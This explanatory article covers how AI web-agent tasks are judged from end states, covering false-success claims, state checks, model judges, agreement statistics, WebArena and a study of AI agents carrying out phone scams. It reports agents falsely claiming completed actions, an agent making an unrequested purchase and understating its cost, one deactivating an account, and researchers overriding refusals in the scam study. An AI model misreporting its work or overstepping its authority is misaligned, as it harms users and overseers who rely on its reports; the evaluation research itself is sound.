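# Checking end states to judge whether AI agents complete tasks on the web

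## What an end state is and how a verdict is reached

An AI web agent is a language model that operates a browser. A person tells it in ordinary language to do something, such as book a room or change an account setting, and the agent reads pages, clicks, types and submits forms until it stops. Researchers compare agents by running them on fixed sets of tasks, called benchmarks, and a person or program must decide whether each attempt did what was asked. That decision can rest on the agent's steps, its own report, or the *end state*, which is the condition of the website, its records and the user's account when the agent stops.

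Suppose the task is to send 50 dollars from a checking account to a saved payee named Dana Reyes. Once the agent stops, five things might count as proof: its closing message, the confirmation page, the request the browser sent, the bank's record of the transfer, and Reyes's balance.

The closing message is the easiest evidence to collect and the weakest. An agent can fill in the transfer form, never submit it, and report that the money is on its way. *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent failures that occur without an attacker, includes a similar case in which an order remains a draft while the agent tells the user it has been placed. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls such a claim a false success and measures how often simulated customer-service agents make one. In 45% of failed airline runs and 47% of failed retail runs, the agent's last message claimed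 an action that had not happened. In telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check the result independently, the share was 3%. These figures are good approximations, because Advani sorted the messages by matching phrases, and a hand check of 200 agreed with the sorting 91.5% of the time.

A confirmation page is better evidence than the agent's own report because it comes from the website, but it is still only what the browser displays. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran agents on 519 tasks twice, once on a normal website and once with a deliberate fault in it. One family of faults sends back a success response while the server changes nothing. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, asked to return an item to a shop, submitted the return, received the false success response and declared itself finished at step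 five without checking the order. Across all the kinds of fault, 54% to 85% of the runs that an agent declared finished had failed, depending on the agent. Yin and colleagues made the sites difficult on purpose, so these figures are not everyday error rates, but they do suggest that agents seldom check whether their actions took effect.

An evaluator can also record the outgoing request and read the amount and payee from it. The request shows what the agent asked for, but not what the bank did with it. The bank may still refuse the transfer for lack of funds or hold it for review. Web servers have a standard reply for requests they have accepted but not yet completed, code 202, "Accepted". The documentation of Apache Juneau, a software library for web services, warns that such a request "might or might not be eventually acted upon".

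The bank's own record is usually the best evidence within reach, but it can accurately show the wrong transfer, such as 50 dollars sent to Dan Reyes. An end state is a snapshot that doesn't include later reversals, so whoever writes the test must decide beforehand whether a "pending" transfer counts, since it may settle tomorrow or bounce back. The intended recipient's balance is closer to what the user cares about, but the evaluator can rarely see it, and it also changes for other reasons. A 50-dollar rise might come from someone else, and a bill paid the same hour might hide the transfer.

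*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, illustrates the same distinction with a flight booking. The agent may say it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

### Why evaluations moved from steps to outcomes

An older way of scoring agents avoids this problem by not checking the result. Someone records a person doing the task, and the score measures how closely the agent's actions match the recording. If the person opened the payments menu and then picked Reyes, an agent that starts from Reyes's contact page loses marks, even though it sends the same 50 dollars. An agent that copies nine of the ten steps but never presses the confirm button scores 90%, even though it sends nothing. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) object in *WebArena*, a benchmark of working websites that researchers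 host themselves, that comparing action sequences ignores both alternative routes and whether the execution worked.

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*, measured how well action matching ranks agents, using Android phone tasks rather than websites. They had people judge the success of three agents and of recorded human demonstrations on 120 tasks, then compared the resulting ranking with the one from action matching. Action matching ranked the larger version of an agent called Auto-UI above the smaller one, although the larger version almost never completed a whole task. The rank correlation with the human judges was 66.7% for action matching, against 100% for each of three automated evaluators that looked at the run as a whole. The 66.7% figure is weak evidence, because with only four entrants a single swapped pair is enough to produce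 it. Their other finding is stronger. About 36% of the human demonstrations they annotated, which action matching uses as its answer key, had failed at the task.

Scoring the outcome removes the need for a reference route. In a shopping task from *EgoUseBench* (2026), the cart must end up holding the right tortilla and the right spread in the right quantities, with no extras. The user sends a follow-up partway through. An agent may wait for it, or act on the first request and then correct the cart, and both routes earn the same score. The rule is short enough to write down:

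Success(x_T) = 1 if N(x_T) = N(g) for some g in G, and 0 otherwise.

Here x_T is the state of the website when the run ends and G is the set of acceptable goal states. N is a normalization that drops details that don't matter, such as the order of items in the cart. For the bank transfer, N would keep the two accounts, the amount and the status, and drop the reference number.

Checking only the end state leaves out how the agent got there. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that final success alone hides large differences in how agents explore, act and fail. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, therefore give each run two scores, one for process and one for outcome. An agent that finds the right product and then hits a login wall can earn full marks for process but still fail on outcome, which depends on whether a reasonable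 user would consider the task done.

### Runs, evaluators and two sorts of task

A *run*, or trial, is one attempt by one agent at one task. Evaluators repeat runs because a model's output varies, so the same agent may pass a task in one run and fail it in another. The *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of observations and actions in a run. Rosset and colleagues write it as (s_0, a_1, s_1, ..., a_T, s_T), where each s is a screenshot and each a is an action.

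The end state can include things that the last screenshot, s_T, doesn't show. *Interactive Reward Agent* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants the Chrome browser to stop opening a certain website at launch. The screenshots before and after the run looked the same, and a model that saw only those scored the run as a failure. An evaluator that could open files searched Chrome's stored preferences, found no trace of the site, and passed the run.

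The *evaluator* is whatever issues the verdict. It may be a *state check*, a program that reads stored records or page contents after the run and compares them with what the task requires. Yin and colleagues give each task two lists, the changes that the agent must make and the data that it must not change. If the task is to mark five unread invoice emails as read, an agent that marks only four fails. An agent that marks all five and an unrelated message also fails, because the extra change is a *side effect*, a change that the task did not ask for. Accidentally paying Reyes 50 dollars a second time would also be a side effect.

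State checks are fast and give the same answer every time, but someone has to write them and foresee every legitimate result. *AgentProofBench* (2026) tests reusable checks partly on whether they recognize all the permitted end states. State checks also work best with access to the server's records, which researchers have on sites they host themselves but seldom on a *live website*, meaning a production site with real users and records.

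A *model judge* is a language model that gives the verdict, either from recorded evidence or by inspecting the environment itself. It needs no script for each task, which makes it attractive on live websites, but it can be misled by an agent that sounds confident. Advani tested five judge models with a range of prompts, including one that supplied the full task specification. None scored above 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones in the customer-service runs, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Confident closing language made the judges more likely to answer "completed", whether or not anything had changed in the database.

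In *manual confirmation*, a person determines the outcome by inspecting the account, the site or the recorded evidence. Anthropic describes human graders as the gold standard for quality, but slow and expensive. For a real bank transfer, having the account holder log in and look may be the only practical option.

The share of runs or tasks that receive a pass is the *success rate*.

Checking the end state suits tasks that change something, but many web tasks only ask for an answer. Zhou and colleagues, for example, include the question of when the user last bought shampoo, which the agent can answer by reading the order history. This doesn't change the website, so the evaluator has no new record to inspect and must compare the agent's reply with a known answer. The two kinds of task also differ in how much harm a mistake can do. Xu (2026), in the survey *AI Agent Systems*, places read-only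 queries at the low-risk end and irreversible operations such as payments at the high-risk end.

A state check is less informative when the agent should refuse a request. If a customer demands a ticket change that the rules forbid, the correct end state is the initial state, so an agent that looked up the rules and declined leaves the same records as one that did nothing.

### Task validity and outcome validity

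*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets out two conditions a benchmark must meet for its scores to measure what they appear to measure. *Task validity* holds when an agent can do the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. *Outcome validity* holds when the evaluator passes a run if and only if the agent did the task.

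WebArena's copy of the discussion site Reddit violates task validity by limiting how often an agent may use it. An agent that knows how to post can be locked out and fail for a reason unrelated to its ability. The refusal problem violates task validity in the opposite way, by letting agents pass without the ability being tested. An agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark.

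WebArena also has problems with outcome validity. On some tasks that ask for an answer, the evaluator accepts any reply that contains the expected text, so an agent can pass even if it surrounds the right answer with irrelevant material. On tasks whose correct answer is "N/A", the model judge accepted an empty reply. Zhu and colleagues estimate that WebArena's evaluation flaws inflate performance by 1.4% to 5.2%.

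Checks can also fail successful runs, and these errors can be much larger. In the Chrome portion of OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, 13 of 46 problems had broken because the live websites had changed since the benchmark's release. Many checks searched for page elements by names that the sites no longer used. These faults lowered one leading agent's measured success rate by 28 percentage points. In their checklist, Zhu and colleagues class this as a failure of task validity because the developers had not frozen the environment. It is equally a failure of outcome validity, because the evaluator failed runs in which the agent had done the task.

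Both conditions depend on people being able to agree on what counts as completing the task. Anthropic describes a flight-booking problem in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the test's designers had planned for, but the evaluator marked the attempt as a failure. Anthropic advises using tasks on which two experts, working separately, would reach the same verdict.

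### Counting an evaluator's errors

Researchers measure how often an evaluator is wrong by comparing its verdicts with a more trustworthy account of the same runs, usually from people. In a hypothetical example, an agent attempts the 50-dollar transfer 100 times, and a person determines what happened each time.

| | Agent did the task | Agent did not do it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator passes the run | 36 | 6 (false passes) | 42 |
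| Evaluator fails the run | 4 (false fails) | 54 | 58 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

A *false pass* is a run that the evaluator scores as a success although the agent did not do the task. A *false fail* is a run scored as a failure although the agent did the task. *Precision* is the share of passes that are correct, here 36 out of 42, or 86%. *Recall* is the share of real successes that the evaluator passes, here 36 out of 40, or 90%. *Raw agreement* is the share of all verdicts that are correct, here 36 plus 54 out of 100, or 90%.

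A published "false-positive rate" may use either of two denominators. Six false passes are 10% of the 60 runs that failed the task and 14% of the 42 runs that the check passed. Yin and colleagues treat the agent's own declaration that it has finished as the verdict, and they use "false-positive rate" for the share of declared-finished runs that had failed, which is one minus precision.

Raw agreement flatters an evaluator when most runs end the same way. If an agent succeeds in 10 runs out of 100, an evaluator that fails every run without looking agrees with the truth 90% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected from chance:

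κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raw agreement and p_e is the agreement expected from two unrelated sets of verdicts with the same totals. For the table, both verdicts would be "done" with probability 0.42 × 0.40 = 0.168 and "not done" with probability 0.58 × 0.60 = 0.348, so p_e is 0.516. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.516) / (1 − 0.516), or about 0.79. For the evaluator that marks everything "not done", p_e is 0.90 and kappa is zero.

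Shi and colleagues published a real table of this kind for their evaluator on 100 desktop tasks. Human reviewers counted 29 successes. The evaluator passed 23 of them and none of the 71 failures, which gives 94% agreement and a kappa of 0.84. Its precision is 100% but its recall is 79%, so anyone relying on it would report a success rate of 23% instead of 29%. On the 15 Chrome tasks, both the reviewers and the evaluator judged every run a failure. Chance agreement there is 1, so kappa is undefined because its formula divides by zero.

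Kappa and raw agreement can rank two sets of verdicts differently. On office-software tasks, the same evaluator agreed with people 85.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.62. *Hippo* (2026) reports a judge that decided whether successes on a map website were flukes. It agreed with people slightly less often, 84.6% of the time, but had a higher kappa of 0.69. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 62% agreement on the office tasks and about 50% on the map site.

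The trusted labels may be wrong, particularly when they come from scripts. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a manual audit of OSWorld's scripts that found no false passes, but two annotators found 37 and 35 false fails, 34 of them in common. In one, the agent had added a spreadsheet column at position D and the script checked only column C. A judge that correctly passed that run would have been scored as wrong.

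False passes and false fails partly cancel in a success rate. In the invented table, the evaluator reports 42% and the true rate is 40%, even though ten of the hundred verdicts are wrong. A success rate should also come with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the experiment. The usual interval accounts for luck in which runs happened to succeed, but not for evaluator errors. With ten thousand runs and the same evaluator, the interval would shrink around 42% rather than the true 40%.

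## Transfers and logins on live websites confirmed by hand

In October 2024, Fang, Bowman and Kang tested whether an AI agent could carry out the online part of a telephone scam, confirming the results by hand on live websites (*Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, 2024). The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed, so its success rates are out of date. The method is still of interest because researchers rarely let an agent send money out of a real bank account and then check that the transfer went through.

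### Five scenarios on real services

The agent talked with a person and operated a browser during the same call. Its five browser tools let it read a page's code, open an address, click, fill in a field and run a script. The scenarios came from the Texas attorney general's list of common scams. Fang and colleagues left out two of the seven entries because those took fewer actions than similar ones they kept. A researcher played a credulous victim. GPT-4o sometimes refuses to handle passwords, and the team overrode those refusals, so the results don't measure how often the model would have declined.

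The researchers judged each run's success by checking on the real service whether the agent had reached the end state. For the bank transfer, they confirmed that money had left a Bank of America account. The two credential scenarios, on Gmail and Instagram, required a successful login. Of the other two scenarios, one involved a transfer from MyMonero, a Monero cryptocurrency wallet, and the other involved a Google Play gift card.

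| Scenario | Successes in 5 runs | Success rate | Actions | Seconds | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto transfer (MyMonero) | 2 | 40% | 16 | 122 | $0.12 |
| Login (Gmail) | 3 | 60% | 5 | 112 | $0.28 |
| Login (Instagram) | 2 | 40% | 4 | 77 | $0.19 |
| Bank transfer (Bank of America) | 1 | 20% | 26 | 183 | $2.51 |
| Gift card (Google Play) | 1 | 20% | 13 | 86 | $0.17 |
| All scenarios | 9 of 25 | 36% | | | |

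The scenarios differ by two successes at most, and five runs each are too few to rank them.

The last three columns cover successful runs only, so the bank and gift card rows each describe a single run. The successful bank transfer cost $2.51, which doesn't include the cost of the four failed attempts. The cost per completed task would be the spending on all runs divided by the number of successes.

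In the successful bank transfer, five of the agent's 26 actions failed and it had to repeat them, but the money still arrived.

In many of the scenarios, most of the failures were transcription errors. On Gmail, for instance, the agent misheard the username or password but got the rest of the task right. The bank's website was harder to operate, and the agent made browsing mistakes there. Both kinds of failure leave the same end state, an account in which nothing has happened, so the researchers had to check the trajectories to tell them apart. Mishearing a password should count against the agent in a test of telephone scams, but the Gmail figure probably understates how well GPT-4o operates a browser.

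### What a look at the account can establish

An entry in the account is strong evidence that the transfer occurred, because the bank records transfers independently of the agent and the researchers knew which transfer to expect.

A transfer changes a balance, but a login may leave only an open session and a security notice. Fang and colleagues describe credential theft as a scam in which the thief also takes data, but they count an attempt as successful once the agent logs in. A pass on Gmail therefore shows that the agent got into the account, but not whether it could have found or copied anything there.

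Fang and colleagues do not report checking whether the bank later held, flagged or reversed the transfer. Money went out in 20% of runs, but the share in which a thief could have kept it may be lower.

The largest gap in the study is persuasion, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge. They cite earlier work that found language models persuasive, but the victim in their own trial needed little persuading. The 36% success rate therefore applies only to cooperative victims. If, hypothetically, only one person in 50 cooperated as fully as the researcher did, the agent would succeed in about 0.7% of calls. The study doesn't show the real fraction, because it included no victims who hung up, gave a false password or rang the bank to check.

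The researcher on the phone may also have affected the browser results. Because mishearing causes so many failures, the results depend a lot on how clearly the person speaks and how patiently they repeat themselves. Someone who knows how the agent works might unintentionally do both better than a stranger.

Fang and colleagues describe no written criteria for a pass, no second checker and no *blinding* (withholding information that might sway the checker's verdict). These gaps hardly matter when a transfer either appears in the account or doesn't, but they matter more in borderline cases, such as a payment of the wrong amount, a transfer scheduled for the next day or a login that stops at a security prompt. There were so few runs that changing a single verdict would move the bank result from 20% to 0% or 40%, and the overall rate by four percentage points.

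In *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark for agents that write web applications, research engineers reviewed 300 test executions without seeing the automatic verdicts. They could settle 261 from screenshots and recorded actions, and agreed with the automatic evaluator on 95.0% of those. For the other 39, they had to inspect the live application, and agreement fell to 38.5%. These were presumably harder cases, so closer inspection doesn't explain the whole drop. But they accounted for 24 of the 37 disagreements, so leaving them out of the validation would have made the evaluator look much better than it was.

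Outsiders cannot repeat the scam trial because Fang and colleagues withheld the agents. They say that releasing the code could help criminals and that keeping it private lets model providers such as OpenAI build defenses. Both reasons are reasonable, but readers must take the researchers' word for nearly all of the 25 verdicts. The paper includes a redacted transcript and a shortened action log for one bank transfer. Redacted account records for the other successes would have let readers check more of the verdicts without giving anyone a working scam agent.

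Monero's public ledger conceals amounts and addresses, so a reader who knew the date and time of a transfer would still need the wallet holder's cooperation to confirm it.

### Restoring the account between runs: WebSP-Eval

Each run on a real account can also change the starting point of the next. If an agent turns off marketing emails in the first run, an agent that does nothing in the second will appear to succeed. Opening a new account for every run would solve this but is impractical for hundreds of runs.

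Ramesh, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *WebSP-Eval*, built a way to reset the account instead. Their benchmark has 200 tasks on 28 live websites, including Amazon, Reddit and GitHub. The tasks include making a profile private, refusing cookies and ending old login sessions. Most need a logged-in account, so the researchers registered accounts under invented identities.

To prepare a task, a researcher sets the account to the desired starting state once, by hand, while a browser extension records the clicks. Before each run, a script finds the same buttons and switches on the current page and repeats the steps. It clicks a switch only if it is in the wrong position, then verifies the change. A few tasks need other preparation. For a task about ending old sessions, the system first logs in to the site five times. For some GitHub tasks, it sets the state through the site's official API.

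Live websites change, so recordings go out of date. Steam, the games store, renamed a menu item during the experiments. Ramesh and colleagues estimate that recording and testing a new sequence takes about two minutes.

The reset also allows a stricter test. For 62 of the tasks, the agent gets the same instruction twice, once with the relevant settings on and once with them off. If the instruction is to turn off an option that is already off, the agent should leave it alone. An agent that does nothing can pass at most one version of each task, so it earns no credit if a task counts only when the agent passes both versions. Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed both versions of 47 tasks, and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro passed both versions of 22. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed another 19 only when the settings started on and 8 only when they started off, which Ramesh and colleagues attribute to models changing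 switches that were already in the right position.

A majority vote among three models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI determines whether a run succeeded. Each model receives the instruction, every action and screenshot from the run, and a list of correct actions that the researchers wrote. Although the accounts are real, nobody checks them afterward. Runs that exceed ten minutes or 20 actions, not counting scrolling and waiting, fail automatically.

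Ramesh and colleagues tested the panel on 200 runs that people had labeled, 115 of them successes. The panel wrongly passed three runs and wrongly failed six, giving a precision of 97.3% and a recall of 94.8%. It agreed with the human labels on 95.5% of runs, with a kappa of about 0.91. These figures may be slightly high, since the researchers used ten of the runs to tune the setup and chose the panel's members by their results on the full set. They later checked 315 failed runs by hand and found that the panel had been wrong about 27, or 8.6%. That review covered only failures, so it gives no new estimate of false passes.

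A deeper problem with the 95.5% is that the people who labeled the runs worked from the recorded trajectories, as the models did. If a setting looked right on screen but was never saved to the account, both could make the same mistake and still agree. Ramesh and colleagues did catch one such failure, in a Steam task where Gemini 3 Pro switched off the two required options but never scrolled down to press "Save Changes". Reopening the settings page in a new session would reveal such failures without anyone having to notice a missing click. The script that prepares each run can already read a switch's position, so having it check again afterward looks like a fairly small addition.

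Reopening the page would still not show whether the website honors the setting. Ramesh and colleagues treat this as a separate question because answering it would mean tracing what data the site collects and where that data goes.

Gemini 2.5 Flash deactivated a Pinterest account when asked to sign out of it. A check limited to whether the user was still signed in might have passed that run. The accident is also a good reason to use invented accounts, although they limit which websites a benchmark can include. Ramesh and colleagues left out banks, which need verifiable personal details, Instagram, which has identity checks, and any site that requires a second login step such as a code sent to a phone. The scam trial could include Bank of America because a person was on the line to read out the code.

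Gemini 3 Pro had the highest success rate, at 82.5% when given only the task and 84.5% when also given directions to the right page. Google's open-weight Gemma 3 27B scored 20% and 25%, respectively. All the tested models have since been superseded. In repeated runs on 98 tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 90% of them at least once in three attempts but only 51% all three times. Those 98 tasks included every task the model had failed the first time and only some of those it had passed, so it would be more consistent on the full benchmark.

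### Trials with real purchases and payments

Journalists have written some of the clearest accounts of agents spending real money. In early 2025, a *Washington Post* writer asked OpenAI's browsing agent Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery, according to an article reprinted by the NZ Herald. The writer had logged in to the grocery services, which had a credit card on file, and then walked away from the computer. A few minutes later, the card's app sent an alert about a purchase on Instacart. Operator had bought eggs for $13.19, and delivery, tip and fees brought the total to $31.43.

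The correct end state for that request was no order. Operator reported the purchase but gave the total as $19.68, probably because the checkout screen hid some of the fees. The writer learned of the order from the card company, which had no connection with the agent or the shop. Checking an account by hand is useful largely because of this independence. Operator also successfully booked a restaurant table and changed a Facebook privacy setting for the same writer, but it got a date wrong on a calendar.

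The newsletter Understanding AI tried OpenAI's later ChatGPT Agent on four tasks, including buying groceries and a light bulb. The agent was much better than Operator at buying groceries but still made mistakes. Trials like these are good for finding kinds of error that a benchmark's designers might not think to look for, but they are too small to give a success rate.

Payment companies have run many more transactions. Visa announced in December 2025 that its partners had completed "hundreds" of controlled purchases by agents on live systems. These purchases show that such payments can go through, but measuring reliability also requires the number of attempts.

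A failed purchase on a live website might not be the agent's fault. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) assessed merchants instead of agents and found that three refused to show their offer pages to visitors that identified themselves as AI agents. Ramesh and colleagues used software to avoid bot detection and to solve the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out. Their success rates therefore apply to agents with that help, and an agent that identified itself as an AI might do worse.

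A later Visa project does report a pass rate, but only for the steps before payment. Visa (2026) gave 22 models 15 shopping challenges, such as choosing a television, and they passed 57.2% of the test runs. Another AI agent played the shopper and volunteered only some of its requirements, according to Roberts (2026), in *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops*. Visa has yet to add checkout, payment and order placement, as 蘇 (2026) reports in *Visa 首創業界 「AI 智慧購物評測」*, so the result mainly reflects whether an agent asks the right questions and picks the right product.

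Researchers who want to test the checkout itself without paying for everything can block the final request, as *ClawBench* (2026) does.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents traded belongings for 69 employees, and people then handed over the actual goods. This wasn't a website task, but its design included a useful precaution. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal*, Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, and only one was binding. Participants didn't learn which until the end, so they couldn't treat it differently while it was running.

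*Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) is the largest of these trials with an exact record of payments, and it relies least on people. The researchers gave 12 models a wallet and 80 tasks that involved buying data, for a total of 960 runs. The sellers were simulated, but the agents paid them in USDC, a digital currency that tracks the dollar, on the public Solana blockchain. A program then compared each charge with the seller's quote, what the seller delivered and the agent's expense report.

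Of the 960 runs, 175 failed, and 119 of those failures included a payment or budget error. In one task, a seller asked for a second payment for a document the agent had already bought. Claude Opus 5.5 refused, bought the document elsewhere and spent $0.022. Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid the same seller another $0.001 and spent $0.013. Both stayed within the $0.024 budget, but Sonnet spent less, so a check on the final balance would have favored it. The program failed Sonnet's run for the duplicate payment, which it detected by matching individual charges to what the agent already owned.

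Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 each passed 79 of the 80 tasks. The difference between these results and the single bank transfer of 2024 does not measure two years of progress, because Chen and colleagues' agents paid small sums through a system built for software and did not have to navigate a bank website or hear a password correctly. Each model attempted each task only once, and BlockRun, the company behind the benchmark, operates the service through which the models ran.

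## Scripted checks on self-hosted websites: WebArena

After every test of an agent on a live website, researchers have to find out what happened in the account and put the account back as it was. Both are much easier when researchers host the website themselves, because they can read its records and restart it from a saved copy. Zhou and colleagues built WebArena this way in 2023, and research groups were still testing new agents on its tasks in late 2026.

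### Working copies with a reset

WebArena's four main sites are an online shop, a discussion forum, a code host and an online store's administration site. The shop and the administration site run on Adobe Magento, the forum runs on Postmill, an open-source counterpart of Reddit, and the code host runs on GitLab. Zhou and colleagues filled most of them with data from real websites, including about 90,000 products and 127,390 forum posts. They also added a map of the northeastern United States and an offline copy of English Wikipedia.

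The agent starts each task logged in as a user with a history. The shopper, for example, has placed more than 35 orders in two years. Questions about those orders have definite answers, which the agent can't know without looking them up.

Each site comes as a Docker image, a package that holds the software and its database. To reset a site, a researcher deletes the running copy and starts a new one from the image, which takes between a few seconds and a minute. The next run begins with the same posts, orders and settings as the last one.

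Zhou and colleagues note that read-only tasks don't need a reset. Skipping it saves time but is safe only if the agent changed nothing by accident.

The 812 tasks come from 241 templates with blanks to fill in. "Fork metaseq" and "Fork all repos from Facebook" share a template, although the second requires copying many code repositories instead of one.

### What the checks compare

In WebArena's tasks, the agent has to find an answer, open a page or change something. Zhou and colleagues wrote three checks for answers and used scripts to check the other two kinds of task.

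| Check | A run passes if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The reply is identical to the reference | "Samantha Jones", the customer with the most cancellations |
| Inclusion | The reply contains each reference string | "Sean Miller" and "sean@gmail.com", for the customer with a given phone number |
| Fuzzy match | GPT-4 judges the reply equivalent to the reference | Walking takes 2h58min and driving 21min |
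| URL match | The browser ends at the reference address | The list of merge requests assigned to the user |
| Page or record check | The stored content contains the required words | A new post in the right forum |

Two people worked out the reference answer to each question, and a third settled disagreements. For tasks that change something, a script finds the relevant content by querying the database, calling the site's programming interface (API) or picking an element out of a web page. It then compares this content with the required text.

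Many tasks need several comparisons, and a run passes only if all of them succeed, as *Secure-CUA* (2026), a study of agent security that uses WebArena, explains. If each comparison c is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, the score is a product:

Score = c_1 × c_2 × ... × c_n

Adding a comparison can remove false passes, but it also creates another way to fail a good run. If two independent comparisons each wrongly reject 3% of good runs, together they reject about 5.9%.

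Some tasks are impossible on purpose. One asks for the shop's phone number, which the site doesn't list, and the correct reply is "N/A".

### One task from instruction to verdict

One task tells the agent to post a question asking "whether I need a car in NYC". The researcher starts the forum site from its image. The agent then finds a suitable forum, fills in the new-post form and submits it. Postmill stores the post and sends the browser to the post's page.

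Once the agent stops, the script uses the last page of the run to find the address of the newest post. It opens that address and reads the text of the page element that holds the post. The run scores 1 if the address contains "/f/nyc", the path of the New York City forum, and the text contains "a car in NYC".

The two comparisons are loose in some ways and strict in others, as a few hypothetical runs make clear.

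| What the agent posts | Verdict | Did it do the task? |
|---|---|---|
| "Do I need a car in NYC?" in the nyc forum | Pass | Yes |
| The same question in the nyc forum, twice | Pass | Yes, with a side effect |
| "Nobody should own a car in NYC" in the nyc forum | Pass | No |
| "Do I need a car in New York?" in the nyc forum | Fail | Yes |
| "Do I need a car in NYC?" in a travel forum | Fail | Arguably |

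Requiring the travel forum is a problem with the task as much as with the check. The instruction doesn't specify where to post, so an agent can fail by picking another sensible forum.

### How each check goes wrong

The inclusion check is easy to pass by accident or by guessing. An agent that pastes the whole customer list into its reply will pass because the list includes Sean Miller's name and email address, even if the agent hasn't worked out which customer has the phone number. Zhu and colleagues found that WebArena does nothing to stop agents from passing this way. It doesn't handle negation either, so "The customer is not Sean Miller" still counts as containing the name.

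The same check can reject a correct answer in different words. ServiceNow's *Data Schema Changes*, part of the documentation for a repaired version of WebArena, gives the example of a question about US international airports within 60 km of Niagara Falls. It asks for each airport's "full address", and agents disagreed about what that meant. One replied with the street, town, county and postcode of Buffalo-Niagara International Airport. (This agent also missed the other airport on the corrected list, so it deserved to fail anyway.)

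Exact matching is stricter, so "The customer is Samantha Jones" fails when the reference is only the name. False passes are rarer because the agent must give the reference and nothing else, but it can still guess a short answer correctly. If the reference itself is wrong, an answer that matches it passes and the correct answer fails.

Fuzzy matching allows for differences in wording but depends on the model's judgment. For one question, how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's Logan airport, the reference answer is 63 minutes. Zhu and colleagues report that an agent answered 45 minutes of walking and 8 of driving, a total of 53, and the model judge marked it correct.

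Zhou and colleagues had tested the GPT-4 judge before using it. Its verdicts matched theirs on 39 of 40 replies, and it made no mistakes on 1,800 generated examples of dates and durations. But those examples tested only whether it could recognize the same value in another format, such as "2:58" for "2h58min". The Boston question also required it to add two numbers and detect that the total was wrong.

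A URL check can pass an agent that gave up or ran out of steps while the right page happened to be open. It can also fail an agent that found the right content at a slightly different address. For example, the reference address for the list of merge requests, which are proposed code changes, ends with the user's name. Adding a sort order would show the same requests, but the address would no longer match.

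Page checks can miss a change that the site has saved. In the forum task, the script looks for a page element by name. If an update to Postmill renamed that element, the script would mark successful runs as failures, as happened in OSWorld when live websites changed. The frozen image prevents this only until someone updates it. A script that starts from the last page of the run could also miss the post if the agent returned to the front page after posting its question.

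False passes happen because the scripts check only where the designers expected a change. An agent that posts the right question but also deletes an old post would still pass. Zhu and colleagues marked WebArena down for this.

### How large the overestimate is

In their detailed findings, Zhu and colleagues report an overestimate of 1.4% to 5.2% from both string matching and the model judge. In their introduction, they give only the 5.2% figure and attribute it to string matching, which may not account for all of it.

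They don't say whether they mean percentage points. If they do, 5.2 points was more than a third of the best agent's score in 2023, but it is a much smaller share of today's scores.

Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that does nothing passes 4.4% of WebArena, because an empty reply can pass the impossible tasks. This fits Zhou and colleagues' published results, which imply that 36 of the 812 tasks are impossible. Google's text-bison-001, the weakest model in the 2023 tests, scored 5.05%, only slightly higher than an agent that does nothing.

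These figures cover false passes only, and false fails may offset them.

### The repair in WebArena Verified

ServiceNow, a business software company, released a corrected version of WebArena in December 2025. The accompanying paper, *WebArena Verified* (El hattami, Thakkar and colleagues, 2025), describes an audit of all 812 tasks. The researchers kept the websites, clarified ambiguous instructions, corrected faulty checks and replaced both substring matching and the model judge with fixed rules.

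The agent must now give its final reply as structured data with named fields. One field records whether the work was retrieving information, changing something or navigating to a page. Another records either success or a specific error, such as "not found" or "permission denied". A third holds any requested data. An agent can no longer pass an impossible task with an empty reply, because it has to report what went wrong.

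Software then compares the data according to its type. ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified* gives the example of a request for monthly order counts from January to May 2023. The agent returned 12, 7, 5, 9 and 5, and labeled the months "Jan", "Feb", "March", "April" and "May". The evaluator converted each label to the full month name in lower case and each count to the same number format, then checked that the results equaled the reference. This method accepts "Jan" for January but rejects a list of every plausible number.

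For the airport question, the revised instructions ask for the name, state and postcode as separate fields. Much of the improvement may come from changes like this, which show agents what a complete answer looks like.

The required labels can create a new kind of false fail. One GitLab task asks the agent to open the user's to-do page, and the agent must also report that the task was navigation. An agent that opens the page but labels the task as retrieval fails, even though the page the user wanted is open.

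ServiceNow defends the labels as a way to catch agents that misunderstood the task. Its example is an agent that should have retrieved data but only opened the page containing it, and still passed the original check. That run should fail, but it would fail without the label because the agent returned no data. On navigation tasks, the label makes the verdict depend partly on how the agent describes its work, though even with a good description, the agent must have visited the right page to pass.

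El Hattami and colleagues report that the repairs cut false fails by about 11% for the one baseline agent they evaluated. If this is a relative reduction, 100 false fails would become about 89. The figure doesn't show how many remain, and an agent that formats its answers differently might benefit more or less. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) has since re-examined failed runs on a smaller set of the original tasks.

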